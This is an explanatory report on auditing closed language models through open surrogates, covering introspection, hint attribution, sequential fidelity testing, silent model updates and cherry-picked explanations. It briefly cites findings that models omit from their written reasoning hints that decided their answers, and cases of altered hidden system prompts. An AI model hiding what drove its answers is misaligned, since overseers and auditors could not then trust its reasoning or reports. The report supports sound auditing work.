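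Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the model has access to something an outsider lacks, but argue that it may only be simulating its answer. To predict the second character of its response, the model can work out the response internally and read off the character, without needing any representation of how it reached the response. They also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input did as well as the models, so success on that task is not evidence that a model can inspect its activations.

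*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, using a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from what an outside observer could infer. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, but that this ability doesn't readily carry over from one task or model to another. For an auditor, whether it counts as introspection matters less than the distinction Singh and colleagues draw, because a model that can predict its response may still be unable to report which sentence caused that response.

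### Training a model to report what influenced it

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model can learn to report such influences. They added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing it changed Qwen3-8B's answer. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. For comparison, they trained Llama 3.1-8B on the same task.

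The trained Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen got both right only 8.9% of the time. It predicted that the answer would change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint changed about half of the answers. At least for this model, asking whether a hint mattered would usually have produced the wrong answer when the hint did matter.

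This is a larger advantage for self-explanation than Binder and colleagues found for follow-up questions. It may have the same cause as their main result, since Qwen can compute its own answer without the hint, while Llama can only predict it. Qwen's report would still be useful in that case, because an attribution measures the effect of removing the hint.

But this method runs into the objection that opened this section. Its training examples come from running deletions on the target, and Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples for some of their tasks. Training is worthwhile only if the model can then explain many more inputs of a similar kind. Outsiders also need permission to fine-tune the closed model, and the result is a modified copy that explains the original. Li and colleagues advise checking the model's explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

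*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) motivated the choice of the hint task. It found that models left a hint out of their written reasoning even when the hint had determined the answer. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore suggest what to test, but an influence missing from the reasoning may still have decided the answer. Deleting the suspected hint from the prompt is a better test and usually an easy one.

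### What only an open model provides

Public weights allow researchers to run analyses that they can't run through direct queries or self-explanations. A single backward pass through an open model computes gradients, which estimate how sensitive its answer is to every token of the prompt. For BoolQ, this takes 3,270 backward passes instead of 476,154 single-word deletions, although the two methods don't measure quite the same thing. Researchers can also read and change an open model's activations, but their findings describe the surrogate, not necessarily the closed model.

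The most practical advantage of an open model is that an auditor with suitable hardware can run it as often as they like, without fees or rate limits. They can therefore search through many combinations of changes to the input. A prompt with eight segments has 256 possible versions if each segment can be kept or removed, and a passage with 20 sentences has 190 pairs of sentences to delete. The auditor's copy also stays available, since no provider can replace it or withdraw its log-probabilities.

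Suppose a longer passage about the Ansel Bridge states in two places that the city closed it to cars. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, but a search on the surrogate finds that deleting both lowers the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 40%. The auditor can then delete the same pair from the target's prompt. This takes two queries if the target returns log-probabilities. If it returns only text, 20 replies before the deletion and 20 after would be enough to detect a change as large as the surrogate's. A drop in the target's probability of "Yes" would show that the pair matters to the target, whatever the surrogate's overall fidelity. The target might still also rely on a sentence that has no effect on the surrogate.

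## How should a surrogate be tested before anyone relies on it, and what can the tests miss?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's closed model relies on applicants' postcodes when it rejects loans, and has 10,000 past applications to examine. A surrogate could save most of the queries, provided it responds to postcodes as the bank's model does. Chlenski and colleagues advise measuring this instead of assuming it, and measuring it at the level of the claim. For the auditor, that could mean the following:

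1. Write down the claim. "The model gives more weight to income than to postcode" is a claim about attributions, so checking whether both models reject the same people doesn't test it.
2. Choose a change to the input that matches the claim. Here, swapping the postcode for one from a richer area is better than deleting it, because every real application has a postcode.
3. Draw a random sample from the applications that the audit covers, not from a public benchmark.
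4. Decide how many applications to test and what score the surrogate must reach, before seeing any results.
5. Make the same changes in both models' inputs and compare how far the log-odds move.
6. Report the score with its floor, its ceiling and its coverage, which is the share of cases where both models returned the numbers needed for the comparison.

Coverage matters because the missing cases are those where the target is most confident, which here would include the clearest rejections.

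The score a surrogate needs depends on how the auditor will use it. If the auditor uses it only to pick out suspicious applications and then queries the bank's model about each one, a mediocre surrogate is good enough. If the auditor relies on the surrogate's explanation without checking the bank's model, the surrogate needs a much higher score, measured on a larger sample. If a surrogate finds the target's most important sentence in 82% of 50 sampled cases, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 71% to 93%. With 500 cases, the margin is about 3 points.

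Chlenski and colleagues also want a fidelity measure to distinguish between pairs of models. One way to check this is to run the test on a surrogate that ought to fail, such as Qwen 2.5-0.5B on BoolQ. A comparison of attention patterns wouldn't pass this check, because even that model attends to much the same tokens as the larger ones.

### Screening in two stages

Liu, Yu and colleagues, who score explanations by neighbourhood accuracy, turned such a test into an automatic procedure. Its first stage runs once per task and compares two explanations of the same input, one computed from the surrogate and one from the target. For input *i*, let *q<sub>S</sub>* be the score of the surrogate's explanation and *q<sub>T</sub>* the score of the direct one. The procedure computes

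$$d_i = q_S(x_i) - 0.9\, q_T(x_i)$$

which is positive if the surrogate's explanation reaches at least 90% of the direct one's score. The steps are:

1. Draw an input at random. If the two models answer it differently, discard it and draw another.
2. Compute both explanations and the difference *d<sub>i</sub>*.
3. Compute a 95% confidence interval for the average difference, using all the inputs so far:

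$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *t* comes from the t-distribution (about 2 for large samples).

4. If the whole interval lies above zero, the surrogate passes. If it lies below zero, the surrogate fails. Otherwise, go back to the first step.
5. If there is still no decision after 50 inputs, the surrogate fails.

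The second stage applies to every input that someone later wants explained. If the surrogate and the target give the same answer, the user gets the surrogate's explanation. If they differ, the procedure computes an explanation directly from the target at full cost.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the first stage by comparing its decisions with the surrogates' actual scores. Its precision, the share of passing surrogates that met the 90% standard, averaged 98.9%. The few that passed wrongly still averaged more than 89% of the direct score. Recall, the share of good surrogates that passed, was 96% to 97% for Kernel SHAP but only 76% to 80% for LIME.

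A good surrogate can fail the test because 50 inputs are sometimes too few. For example, the average difference for Qwen 2.5-7B and GPT-4o on MMLU is about 0.808 − 0.9 × 0.880, or 0.016. If the individual differences had a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the margin of error after 50 inputs would be 0.028, which is larger than the average difference, so the test would end without a decision. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest screening several surrogates at once, since surrogates are cheap to run and the tester can store the target's outputs and reuse them for each one.

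They report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o, including the cost of the screening and the fallback. This figure assumes that the surrogate costs nothing to run. Their results for LIME correspond to these savings:

| Saving on GPT-4o with the best surrogate | SST | MMLU | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate run locally, counted as free | 92.9% | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| Surrogate paid for through an API | 90.3% | 79.3% | 91.9% |

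With paid surrogates, the average saving over both explanation methods is about 87%. The saving is smallest on MMLU, probably in part because each of its five subjects has only about 264 questions and the screening can use 50 of them. The saving also depends on how expensive the target is. For GPT-4o mini, the best paid surrogate saves only 65% on MMLU.

### Looking at the data after every input

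A 95% confidence interval computed once misses the true value 5% of the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues recompute theirs after every input and stop as soon as it gives a clear answer, so they have up to 49 chances to stop on a wrong one.

Medical statisticians have long known this problem. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would show a "significant" difference if researchers repeatedly tested the data at the 5% level as it accumulated. The rate was 19% with ten tests and 32% with fifty. Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, simulated something closer to the surrogate test, starting with six cases and rerunning a t-test after each new one. The false alarm rate exceeded 10% by the tenth case and 15% by the sixteenth.

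For a surrogate whose true score is exactly on the 90% line, about half of these false alarms would be passes. Pocock's figure for fifty tests suggests that such a surrogate passes about 16% of the time, compared with only 2.5% for a single interval. Early stopping does seem to occur. A 96% saving on the 200 Natural Questions means the whole procedure cost as much as eight direct explanations, so the test of the best surrogate apparently ended after at most eight questions.

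The high precision is consistent with an inflated error rate, because precision also depends on how many candidates are good. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates meet the standard and ten fall just short. If the test passes 77% of the good ones and 16% of the others, it passes 69.3 good surrogates and 1.6 bad ones on average, which is a precision of 98%. The inflated error rate did little harm in these experiments, but it could do more harm where most candidates are mediocre. A surrogate far below the standard would rarely pass in either case.

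There are two ways to repair the test. The first, Pocock's method, fixes the number of looks at the results in advance and uses a stricter significance level for each look. With five looks, each needs a significance level of 1.58% to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, so one could check after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 inputs using 98.4% confidence intervals. According to *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends planning looks in advance in this way for clinical trials.

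The other repair is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals *C<sub>n</sub>* wide enough to satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(\mu \in C_n \text{ for every } n\bigr) \geq 0.95$$

where μ is the true average difference. The tester can then look after every input and stop at any time. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, construct such sequences for the t-test, assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares the two approaches on simulated survey data with no real effect, testing after every ten respondents up to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave a false positive in about 35% of the simulations, and tests designed for repeated looks in fewer than 5%. The wider intervals have a cost, though, because more good surrogates would reach the limit of 50 inputs without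 a decision.

### What a pass establishes

Even a correct pass means only that the surrogate's explanations average 90% of the direct score on inputs that both models answer alike. A surrogate could pass by matching the direct explanation on 80% of inputs and scoring half as high on the other 20%, and the user wouldn't know which inputs had the worse explanations. The second stage doesn't identify them, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons. The surrogate's support would be a sensible extra filter, at least on questions like BoolQ's.

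The test also inherits the weakness of neighbourhood accuracy, so an empty explanation that always predicts "no change" could pass. Subtracting its score *q*₀ from both sides would fix that:

$$d_i = \bigl(q_S - q_0\bigr) - 0.9\,\bigl(q_T - q_0\bigr)$$

If GPT-4o kept its answer on 75% of the copies, Qwen's average difference on MMLU would fall from 0.016 to −0.059, and Qwen would fail.

### Inputs unlike the tested ones

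The auditor's sample comes from past applications, but the bank may start lending to small businesses next year. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studied how well simplified versions of a model stay faithful to it on unfamiliar inputs. One might expect these versions to be more faithful than a separately trained surrogate.

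Friedman and colleagues trained small language models to predict the closing brackets in sequences such as "([])[]", where every bracket has to close in the right order. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The researchers then simplified the models by compressing the vectors from which an attention head computes its weights, keeping as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified model often differed from it.

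Another simplification put all of an attention head's weight on a single token. It matched the original model even on new patterns and diverged only when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. A surrogate can make a model look either less or more capable than it is, and passing one test on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee passing another.

The gap also appeared in larger models that completed Java code. Simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, especially when the next characters repeated a name from earlier in the program. In one model, simplifying a single attention head lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

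This is likely because simplification keeps the features that account for most of the variation in a model's vectors and drops weaker ones that matter only on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two dimensions of its internal vectors was enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but identifying the hard one better than chance required keeping at least four.

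These experiments used small models, and a separately trained surrogate such as Qwen doesn't lose features through compression. It may handle new inputs well but differently from the target, because nothing in its training ties its behaviour on those inputs to the target's. A good score on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the two models will agree on new ones. The auditor can at least score unusual groups separately, such as very long applications or ones in another language, and repeat the test when the bank's customers change.

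### Behaviour that only the target has

A closed model may have learned from private data, such as the bank's own past decisions. The provider may also add hidden instructions before every prompt or filter the answers. The surrogate has none of these. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. Studying an open model could not have revealed those instructions. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

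Comparing the two models' answers catches such behaviour only when it changes the answer. For example, a hidden instruction might tell the bank's model to treat one postcode as high-risk. Both models reject an applicant from that postcode who also has a low income. The surrogate's explanation cites income, and it passes the check because the two answers match.

A random sample will probably miss the problem too. If the postcode appears in one application in 1,000, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none, and a sample of 500 still has a 61% chance. Random sampling is right for estimating how well a surrogate does in general, but to check a suspicion about particular inputs, someone has to write test cases for it and run them on the target. The auditor could take a few borderline applications and swap in each postcode in turn.

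### The model behind the name can change

A surrogate that passes in March may no longer match the model the provider serves in May. In the repeat runs by Chlenski and colleagues, GPT-4o's attributions correlated at .891 with those from about two months earlier, compared with .953 between runs close together. If the noise was the same in both periods, dividing the first figure by the second gives the correlation between the stable parts of the attributions, about .93. So GPT-4o had changed how it weighed the prompts, though not drastically.

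How often this happens depends on the provider. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular company) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, but one was on Microsoft Azure's GPT-4o. Of the 37, 34 were on open-weight models, so a hosted copy of an open model isn't necessarily stable either. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID.

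*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to judge another model's work, and measured how strongly its judgements shifted that model's preferences. The effect was 1.18 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros.

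Detecting a change can be cheap if the API returns log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. They average each listed token's log-probability separately over earlier and later requests, then average the absolute differences across tokens. A shuffling test, like the one Rauba and colleagues use, shows whether the result is larger than noise would produce. In experiments on open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the generated text.

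After an alarm, the attributions have to be measured again, because the alarm doesn't show whether they have changed. If a model doesn't provide log-probabilities, one can regularly send it a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that such prompts revealed within hours that a provider had restricted access to a model. Restricted access is much easier to notice than a slight shift in behaviour, which would take many repeated replies to detect.

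A surrogate needs a new test whenever the provider announces a new version of the closed model. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared how models graded essays before and after five version updates. The study could not show for any of the five that grading quality had stayed within limits set in advance.

### When several surrogates pass

Several surrogates can match the same target equally well and still give different explanations. This is an instance of the "Rashomon effect", which *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces to the statistician Leo Breiman. If two surrogates' attributions each have a squared correlation of .4 with the target's, and both correlations are positive, the formula for chained correlations allows the correlation between the two surrogates' attributions to be anywhere from −.2 to 1. Even if both squared correlations are .8, it could be as low as .6. Two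 surrogates could therefore pass the same test even though one attributes a rejection to income and the other attributes it to the postcode.

This matters most when the person choosing a surrogate has an interest in the result. A bank accused of discriminating by postcode could try ten open models and present the one that cites income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this risk for simple fitted approximations, where many candidates can be about equally faithful to a model yet differ in how fair they make it look. One proposed safeguard is to examine all the similarly faithful candidates. Another is to compute fidelity separately for different groups of people, since a surrogate that is much less faithful for one group may misrepresent how the model treats that group.

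Trying many surrogates also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If ten bad surrogates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests on the same inputs aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but the remedy is still to choose the surrogate on one sample, test it on a fresh one, and report every candidate.

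The auditor, not the bank, should pick the surrogate and the inputs before seeing any explanations. If several surrogates pass the tests but disagree about an application, the auditor has good reason to query the bank's model directly about it. None of these precautions can fully rule out an explanation designed to mislead.
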